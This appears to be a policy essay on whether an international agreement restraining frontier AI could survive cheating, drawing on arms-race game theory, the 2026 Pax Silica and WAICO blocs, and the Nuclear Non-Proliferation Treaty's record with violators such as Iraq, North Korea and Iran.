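The political scientist Samuel Huntington argued that every apparent three-sided arms race was really a collection of separate races between pairs of states. If he was right, negotiators could deal with each pair in turn.

Zagare (2021), in *Multilateral Arms Races*, thinks the historical record contradicts this. He cites the naval race among Britain, the United States and Japan that ended with the Washington treaty of 1922, and the tangled naval rivalries of five European powers in the early 1890s. He also discusses the treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union banned their ground-launched intermediate-range missiles. The United States left it in 2019, officially because Russia had violated it. Zagare thinks the main target was China, which was building up such missiles while the treaty prevented the United States from deploying its own in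 Asia. A pact between the two leading AI states could fail for the same reason if a third state caught up.

In his model, three states each choose whether to arm. The table gives a state's payoff.

| What the other two do | It restrains itself | It arms |
|---|---|---|
| Both restrain themselves | 1 | 4/3 |
| One does | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Neither does | −1/3 | 0 |

Arming always adds 1/3 to a state's payoff, so all three states arm and get 0. If one state is certain to arm, the other two would each get 1/3 by both restraining themselves, which is better than 0, but either could get 2/3 by arming while the other restrains itself. The two therefore face their own prisoner's dilemma within the larger one, and a bloc would need a leader or an institution strong enough to solve it.

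Zagare gives a rule for when such a group is worth forming. Let r be the total benefit that one state's restraint brings to all the states, divided by what that state gives up. A group of m states out of n gains from restraint, even if no other state restrains itself, when m is greater than n/r. In the example r is 2, so two states out of three are enough. With twenty states and the same r, the group would need eleven members.

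Once a group exists, it can offer other states benefits for joining. With two states restraining themselves, the three payoffs are 1/3, 1/3 and 4/3, which add up to 2. If the third state joins, the total rises to 3. The first two could then raise the third's payoff to 5/3 and still keep 2/3 each, leaving all three better off. This might avoid Barrett's result that an agreement can stall at two members while the outsiders do best. The group needs something to offer, such as access to chips or a security guarantee, and must withdraw it if the new member cheats. Zagare concludes that the conditions for ending a many-sided race are generally quite restrictive.

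The naval conferences of the 1920s roughly followed this pattern. At Washington in 1921, the United States and Britain agreed on the outlines first and offered Japan three tons of battleships for every five of theirs. Japan accepted after they let it keep a new battleship, the Mutsu, and promised not to fortify bases in parts of the Pacific. In 1927, the British and Americans could not agree on what equality in smaller ships meant, and the talks failed. They settled that question in 1929, and Japan accepted further limits the next year. But in 1934, Japan decided that the terms no longer suited it and gave notice that it would leave the Washington treaty.

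A third party could break the tie that would result if only a cheat and its victim voted. In Zagare's three-state example, restraint by all three would win a majority vote against any other outcome, because at least two states always prefer it. But a majority is useful only if some institution can enforce its decision, and neither Washington nor Beijing is likely to accept such an institution.

### The AI groupings of 2026

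Neither leading power has a bloc that could answer for its members in this way. The United States leads Pax Silica, an initiative to secure AI supply chains. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026) reports that it grew from seven countries in December 2025 to 25 signatories by August 2026. The European Commission signed on behalf of the EU in June, and Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* also includes Taiwan in the group. The group therefore covers most of the advanced chip supply chain.

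Pax Silica has little power. In its founding text, which appears in the Lithuanian government's *Pax Silica Declaration*, the signatories intend to cooperate on investment, infrastructure and the protection of sensitive technology, but they accept no limits on AI, no inspections and no penalties. Ten of them, including Japan, South Korea, India, Singapore, Britain and the United Arab Emirates, signed a further declaration in San Francisco on 15 November. According to Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), they proposed five working groups, including one on supply chains and another on AI security.

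The initiative currently works against restraint. In June, 35 countries signed a related statement that favours pro-growth policies over strict regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). One of the initiative's projects, Pax Pass, could still be useful to a future agreement. It is a pilot scheme to modernise cargo handling, starting in Panama, and Bean suggests that its live tracking data could help enforce export controls on AI chips. The data would also show Washington more of what its partners were buying and shipping.

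China's counterpart is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai. Twenty-nine countries, including Russia, Pakistan and Indonesia, signed its founding agreement on 16 July, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). By November the number had risen to 38, and China had become the first to approve the agreement, as EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reports. China says WAICO will focus on practical partnerships and on building expertise in the Global South. None of its announced tasks involves inspecting members or limiting their AI.

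The EU has much stronger legal powers. Under its AI Act, developers must notify the Commission of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, ten times the level at which the draft by Scher and colleagues would ban training. The Commission can test these models, fine their developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover and order a model off the European market. But the Act does not cap training, and it exempts military and national security uses, so the Commission could not guarantee that a French defence project kept to an agreed limit.

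It is also unclear whether the EU would join an American bloc or form a third one. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) presents membership as a contribution to Europe's technological sovereignty, which suggests Europe would not want the United States to represent it.

Some countries with important data centres or developers fit neither bloc. Canada has joined neither group, and Saudi Arabia's talks about Pax Silica were at an early stage in January, according to The National's *UAE joins US-led Pax Silica to boost AI goals* (2026). Kazakhstan has joined both. If inspectors became suspicious of a data centre there, each bloc's leader could tell the other to deal with it.

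A company based in one bloc can also own data centres in the other. Singapore belongs to Pax Silica, while Supercar Blondie's *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries signing up* lists Malaysia as a founding member of WAICO. The Singaporean company whose Malaysian data centres seem to hold fewer chips than it imported therefore operates in both blocs. The United States and China could each blame the other's partner for the missing chips. To prevent this, an agreement would have to specify whether the responsible bloc leader is determined by the location of the chips, of their owner or of the customer renting them.

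## How did the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty survive violations by its members?

The treaty on conventional forces in Europe had 30 parties and never recovered from losing Russia. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) has six times as many parties, and it survived losing North Korea in 2003. Since the NPT took effect in 1970, the IAEA has reported six members for breaking the inspection agreements it requires, and one of them, North Korea, now has nuclear weapons. If one member's cheating were enough to make a large agreement collapse, the NPT should have collapsed in the 1990s.

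The treaty allows five states to have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. All other members promise never to acquire them and to let the IAEA check their civil nuclear material. In return, they may develop nuclear energy with other members' help, and the five promise to pursue disarmament. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports 191 parties, apparently still including North Korea. Israel, India and Pakistan never joined, and all three have nuclear weapons.

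### Iraq, North Korea, Libya and Syria

In the 1980s, IAEA inspectors regularly visited Iraq's main nuclear research centre and reported nothing wrong. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers. That summer they caught Iraqi soldiers driving away uranium-enrichment equipment on trucks, and in July the IAEA's board found Iraq in breach. In September inspectors found documents on bomb design. There was no serious doubt that Iraq had been trying to build a bomb. Inspectors dismantled the programme while UN sanctions continued.

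No member left the treaty in response. In 1997, the International Atomic Energy Agency's board approved a stricter, voluntary inspection agreement that made it easier to look for undeclared sites. The treaty also survived the false alarm about Iraq's weapons in 2002 and 2003, though the invasion that followed overthrew Iraq's government.

The evidence against North Korea was weaker at first. After the IAEA demanded special inspections in 1993, North Korea gave notice that it would leave the treaty, then suspended the notice a day before it took effect. In 1994, it agreed to freeze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and two power reactors. The deal broke down in late 2002, after American officials accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea left the treaty in January 2003, complaining of American threats, and tested a bomb in October 2006. The Security Council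 then imposed sanctions, with Russia and China voting in favour. South Korea and Japan, the members with the most to fear, stayed in the treaty and did not build weapons.

In October 2003, American and British intelligence had a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya diverted to an Italian port. Libya was already negotiating with the two governments, and in December it admitted that it had a nuclear weapons programme and said it would give it up. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency, who had missed the programme, then saw equipment and a bomb design that Libya had bought from the network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. The agency's board found Libya in breach in 2004 but praised its cooperation and sought no penalty. No other member left the treaty. In 2011, rebels overthrew Muammar Gaddafi with the help of NATO air strikes, and North Korea has since pointed to his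 fate as a reason to keep its own weapons.

Israeli aircraft destroyed a building in Syria's eastern desert in September 2007, before the IAEA had found Syria in violation. Syria cleared away the ruins. Inspectors were able to visit only once, in 2008, and found particles of processed uranium. In 2011, the IAEA judged that the building had very likely been a nuclear reactor. Its board found Syria in breach by 17 votes to 6, with 11 abstentions, but the Security Council took no action. Again, no member responded by leaving the treaty or building nuclear weapons.

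The sixth state, Romania, reported itself in 1992. Its new government disclosed that the communist regime had secretly separated a tiny amount of plutonium.

### Iran

Iranian exiles revealed a secret enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002. The IAEA's board found Iran in breach in 2005, and the Security Council imposed sanctions from 2006. In 2015, Iran accepted limits on enrichment in exchange for relief from sanctions, but the United States left that deal in 2018 and Iran gradually exceeded the limits.

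The latest dispute began with traces of uranium at sites Iran had never declared, which the agency had been asking about since 2018, according to The Iran Primer's *IAEA Board of Governors Censures Iran* (2024). Western officials suspect that the traces come from a weapons programme that ended in 2003, while Iran says that it has never sought a bomb, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports. On 12 June 2025, the board found Iran in breach because it had failed for more than six years to give credible answers. The board could therefore be confident that Iran had not cooperated, but it could be much less confident about what Iran had done, and its finding did not establish that Iran was building a weapon.

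Israel began bombing Iran the next day, and the United States struck three nuclear sites on 22 June. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors, and on 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation, according to Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), an Iranian edition of the agency's latest report. In September, Iran and the agency agreed in Cairo on how inspections could resume. Later that month, Britain, France and Germany used a clause of the 2015 deal to restore UN sanctions, though Russia and China deny that this was legally valid. In November, Iran declared that the Cairo agreement was over.

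The board was supposed to report its finding to the Security Council but repeatedly put this off to give Iran more time, as the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026) explains. Meanwhile, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. A memorandum signed in June was meant to end that war, but the deadline for a final agreement passed in August and it was unclear whether the talks would continue, according to Xinhua's *Iran's decision on NPT withdrawal depends on U.S. behavior* (2026).

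The IAEA board finally reported Iran to the UN Security Council on 9 September, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions, according to IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026). China, Russia and Niger voted against. Further UN penalties are unlikely, since Russia and China can veto them.

Before the first strikes, the agency calculated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. By the agency's usual yardstick, that would be enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. Inspectors no longer know where it is. Murphy's (2026) *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* reports that in the most recent quarter they could visit only the undamaged power plant at Bushehr. The agency hasn't found that Iran diverted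 material, but says it cannot rule this out. Its head, Rafael Grossi, has seen no sign that Iran is repairing the damaged sites, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين*.

Iran was still a member of the treaty in late November 2026, but it faced considerable pressure to leave. Its foreign ministry said on 23 November that it had received no decision to withdraw, according to TASS's *Iran has yet to communicate its decision regarding NPT membership to MFA*. In Tehran Times' *130 Iranian lawmakers call for legal process to withdraw from NPT*, the lawmakers complain that inspections brought Iran no security and helped its enemies choose targets. Fakti.bg's *Iran Has Not Decided to Withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* reports that the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that appoints the supreme leader, called on 12 November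 for a discussion of withdrawal. A state that wants to leave must give three months' notice and explain which extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests, which Iran could easily do.

### The 2026 Review Conference

Members meet about every five years to review the treaty. The 2015 and 2022 conferences ended without an agreed text, and the 2026 conference did too, on 22 May.

The main obstacle to consensus at the 2026 Review Conference was a sentence declaring that Iran can never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. The United States insisted on language criticising Iran. Iran rejected it and objected that the drafters had removed a condemnation of the attacks on its nuclear sites, according to Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*. The conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, saw no consensus and never put the text forward.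 He then tried to save at least a decision on improving the review process, but Russia, China and Iran blocked that too, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026).

At the 2015 review conference, the United States objected to a proposed conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. In 2022, Russia objected to references to the Ukrainian nuclear power plant it was occupying. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, concludes that review conferences should stop concentrating on regional disputes. That might not be enough, because the clashes of 2015 and 2022 hid wide disappointment with weak drafts, as Elbahtimy (2026) recalls in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock*. Flatoff and Kimball report that in 2026 the five recognised nuclear powers worked together to remove specific promises on disarmament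 from the text. A paragraph on North Korea's weapons also disappeared, apparently because Russia objected.

The conference did suffer from having too many members, because it needed consensus, so a few governments could block a joint statement by all the others. But the members lost only the statement. Their legal obligations continue, as the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, pointed out afterwards. The IAEA's board decides by vote, so it could report Iran four months later despite Russian and Chinese opposition. Viet feared, before and after the meeting, that repeated failures would gradually erode the treaty's credibility. The next conference is in 2031.

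### Why the other members stayed

In the earlier model, where a flag on any member makes every member resume racing, the NPT would have ended in July 1991. Instead, governments directed sanctions, inspections, negotiated deals or military strikes at the suspected state. No member claimed that Iraq's breach released it from its own promise. Governments could target their responses because enrichment plants and reactors stand on a state's territory, so there was little doubt about which state was responsible. Khan's network was harder to trace, and it sold equipment for years before governments exposed it.

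Most members also had little reason to react to violations. A North Korean bomb, for example, hardly changes Peru's security. States that had reason to fear a violator are a better test of whether violations spread.

| Threatened state | Source of the threat | Protector with nuclear weapons | Did it seek its own? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran, from the 1980s | Iraq | None | Probably, until about 2003 |
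| South Korea | North Korea | United States | Not in response, though the idea is popular |
| Japan | North Korea | United States | No |
| Turkey | Iran | United States, through NATO | No |
| Saudi Arabia | Iran | No treaty guarantee until 2025 | No known programme, but it has threatened to |

The first row is the main exception to the claim that violations did not spread. Iraq's cheating may have encouraged Iran's, though this took years and involved only one neighbour. Iran began its secret enrichment work in 1985, during a long war with Iraq, and it had taken Iraq's nuclear ambitions seriously enough to bomb an Iraqi reactor in 1980. Its suspected weapons work stopped in 2003, the year the United States overthrew Saddam Hussein. Iran also had other reasons to stop, since exiles had just exposed Natanz and American troops were now in neighbouring Iraq.

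Alliances seem to explain much of the difference between Iran and the states that held back. In January 2023, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, suggested that his country might build its own nuclear weapons if the North Korean threat grew. Three months later, the United States promised to consult South Korea more closely on nuclear planning, and South Korea reaffirmed its commitment to the NPT. The Saudi crown prince said in 2018 that if Iran built a bomb, his country would build one too as soon as possible. In 2025, Saudi Arabia signed a defence pact with Pakistan, but it's unclear whether Pakistan's nuclear weapons would protect it.

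Governments also had time to respond. More than thirteen years passed between North Korea's first notice of withdrawal and its first nuclear test, and Iraq worked for most of a decade without finishing a bomb. Years of talks and threats did not stop North Korea, but the delay meant that South Korea and Japan didn't have to decide within weeks whether to arm.

The benefits of membership are a weaker explanation. Members can buy reactors and fuel more easily than outsiders. This may help explain why Iran still admits inspectors to Bushehr, which runs on Russian fuel, but Bushehr is also its least sensitive major site. India gained access to nuclear trade in 2008 without joining the treaty. The Iranian lawmakers argue that Iran never received the benefits it was promised.

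### Did the treaty restrain anyone?

Most members of the NPT have probably never wanted nuclear weapons. A state with almost no temptation to cheat will comply with almost any agreement, so its compliance is little evidence of the agreement's strength. Sceptics conclude that most of the restraint under the NPT would have happened without it. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued more generally in *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996) that states keep most of their treaties because most treaties require little more than states would have done anyway.

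Several facts support the sceptics. India, Pakistan and Israel, which wanted weapons badly, stayed out of the treaty. Sweden had spent two decades studying how to build a bomb, but was already abandoning the idea when it signed in 1968. South Korea and Taiwan both ran weapons programmes as members, and American pressure stopped them.

Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu's *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016) found that members of the treaty were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons, even after it tried to correct for the tendency of states uninterested in these weapons to join. The correction can only be approximate, because nobody can directly observe how much a government wanted a bomb. The treaty's defenders often cite weaker evidence, which is that John F. Kennedy warned in 1963 that there might be 15 to 25 nuclear powers by the 1970s, and today there are nine. This comparison proves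 little because Kennedy could have been wrong.

The treaty probably mattered most for governments that were undecided about building a bomb. It gave them some assurance that their neighbours weren't building one, and it gave domestic opponents of a bomb a legal argument. South Africa built six bombs, then dismantled them and joined the treaty in 1991, when it wanted to end its isolation. The treaty gave South Africa a recognised way to prove its change of policy, though it didn't cause that change.

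Membership grew from about 140 in 1990 to 178 in May 1995, when the members agreed to extend the treaty indefinitely. By then they all knew that Iraq had violated the treaty and suspected that North Korea was violating it. Many of the states that joined may have given up little by doing so, but they evidently did not see the two cases as a reason to stay out.

### Two-party treaties that ended

The two main treaties that limited US and Russian nuclear missiles in recent decades have ended. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned US and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By 1991, the two countries had destroyed 2,692 of them.

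In 2014, the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a cruise missile forbidden by the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. Russia denied it and made counter-accusations, mainly that American launchers in Romania could also fire forbidden missiles. Inspections under the treaty had ended in 2001, so inspectors could not settle the dispute. In early 2019, Russia displayed the missile and claimed that its range was 480 kilometres, just short of the banned range, but no NATO member was persuaded. The United States withdrew from the treaty that August. Zagare thinks its real concern was China. Either way, the treaty's end resembled the model of a two-state pact in which the victim punishes a suspected breach by racing too.

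New START, signed in 2010, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each and allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia later refused to let them resume. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, during its war in Ukraine, but said it would keep to the limits. The treaty expired in February 2026 because it allowed only one extension, which they had already used. At the Review Conference that spring, Russia and China urged the United States to consider a Russian offer to respect the limits for another year. The United States wants talks that include China, and China says it has no interest in them while its arsenal is so much smaller than the other two.

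The NPT, with 191 parties, has lasted 56 years, while the INF Treaty and New START, each with two main parties, lasted 31 and 15 years. This doesn't show that large agreements are sturdier. A two-party treaty ends when one state leaves, whereas the NPT would still have about 190 parties if Iran left. The two-party treaties also limited weapons that both governments already had and wanted, while the NPT mainly binds states that have no nuclear weapons.

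Other treaties don't follow a pattern either. In the 1980s, the Soviet Union built a large radar at Krasnoyarsk that violated its 1972 treaty with the United States on missile defences. It admitted the breach in 1989 and agreed to dismantle the radar. The treaty survived until 2002, when the United States left to build defences against other countries. So a pact between two states can survive cheating, and one with 30 parties can still fail, as the treaty on conventional forces did. These cases are enough to rule out the claim that a single cheat always destroys a large agreement, but they are too few and too different to show how much adding members helps or hurts.

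### How far the comparison with AI goes

The NPT's history suggests that members of an AI agreement could keep restraining themselves after a breach if they respond only to the violator and protect the states it threatens. This would probably be harder with AI, for several reasons.

The first difference is how quickly members would need to respond to a violation. The IAEA's board took almost 15 months to report Iran to the Security Council after finding it in breach. In Gan's model of an AI pause, a secret project needs at most a year to catch up with the leader, so if members of an AI agreement took as long as the board, the project would catch up before they acted.

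Missing a single breach may also have far worse consequences under an AI agreement than under the NPT. The NPT failed to stop North Korea from building a bomb, and the other members have lived with that bomb for twenty years. If Scher and colleagues are right about superintelligence, an AI agreement would have to prevent every such failure.

Nuclear facilities are easier to see than AI research, but inspectors still missed the Iraqi and Libyan programmes, and Israel, rather than inspectors, found the Syrian reactor. Large data centres may be about as visible as enrichment plants. But uranium leaves particles that inspectors can detect years later, which is how suspicions about Iranian work from before 2003 led to a finding in 2025. The records of a training run are easier to erase, so inspectors who miss a run while it is happening may need a whistleblower to learn of it.

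Commercial value makes violating an AI agreement more tempting. Nuclear power stations mostly run on uranium enriched to 5 per cent or less, and a bomb typically needs about 90 per cent, so the NPT can permit a civil industry while banning weapons. Separating permitted from banned uses is much harder in AI, because the most capable models are also the product companies sell. No state stood to lose export markets by giving up the bomb. An AI agreement could let companies keep selling existing models, but their shareholders and governments would still give up the profits from better ones.

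Iran's case also shows a risk of attacking sites that inspectors are monitoring. Before June 2025, the IAEA knew how much highly enriched uranium Iran had and could verify it. Strikes that month badly damaged the enrichment plants, but inspectors then lost track of the uranium. If a state bombed another's declared data centres because of a doubtful alarm, the victim might well move its surviving chips to undeclared sites. Other members could also decide that declaring their data centres had given potential attackers a list of targets.

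AI restraint would differ from the NPT most in requiring the leading powers to restrain themselves. The NPT lets the five strongest states of its day keep their nuclear weapons, which gives them a strong interest in enforcing it against everyone else. Their own commitment to pursue disarmament is vague, and they have been slow to act on it. The United States and Russia still held about 90 per cent of the world's 12,241 nuclear warheads in January 2025, according to figures in Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). They have far fewer than in the 1980s, but they made many of those cuts under separate treaties with each other.

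In the draft by Scher and colleagues, by contrast, the United States and China would accept the same cap on training as everyone else. The NPT is therefore a reasonable guide to how such an agreement might retain the sixteen or so other states that matter, most of which would give up less than the two frontier states and would have powerful neighbours or allies to consider. The INF Treaty and New START are closer comparisons for the United States and China, and neither is still in force.
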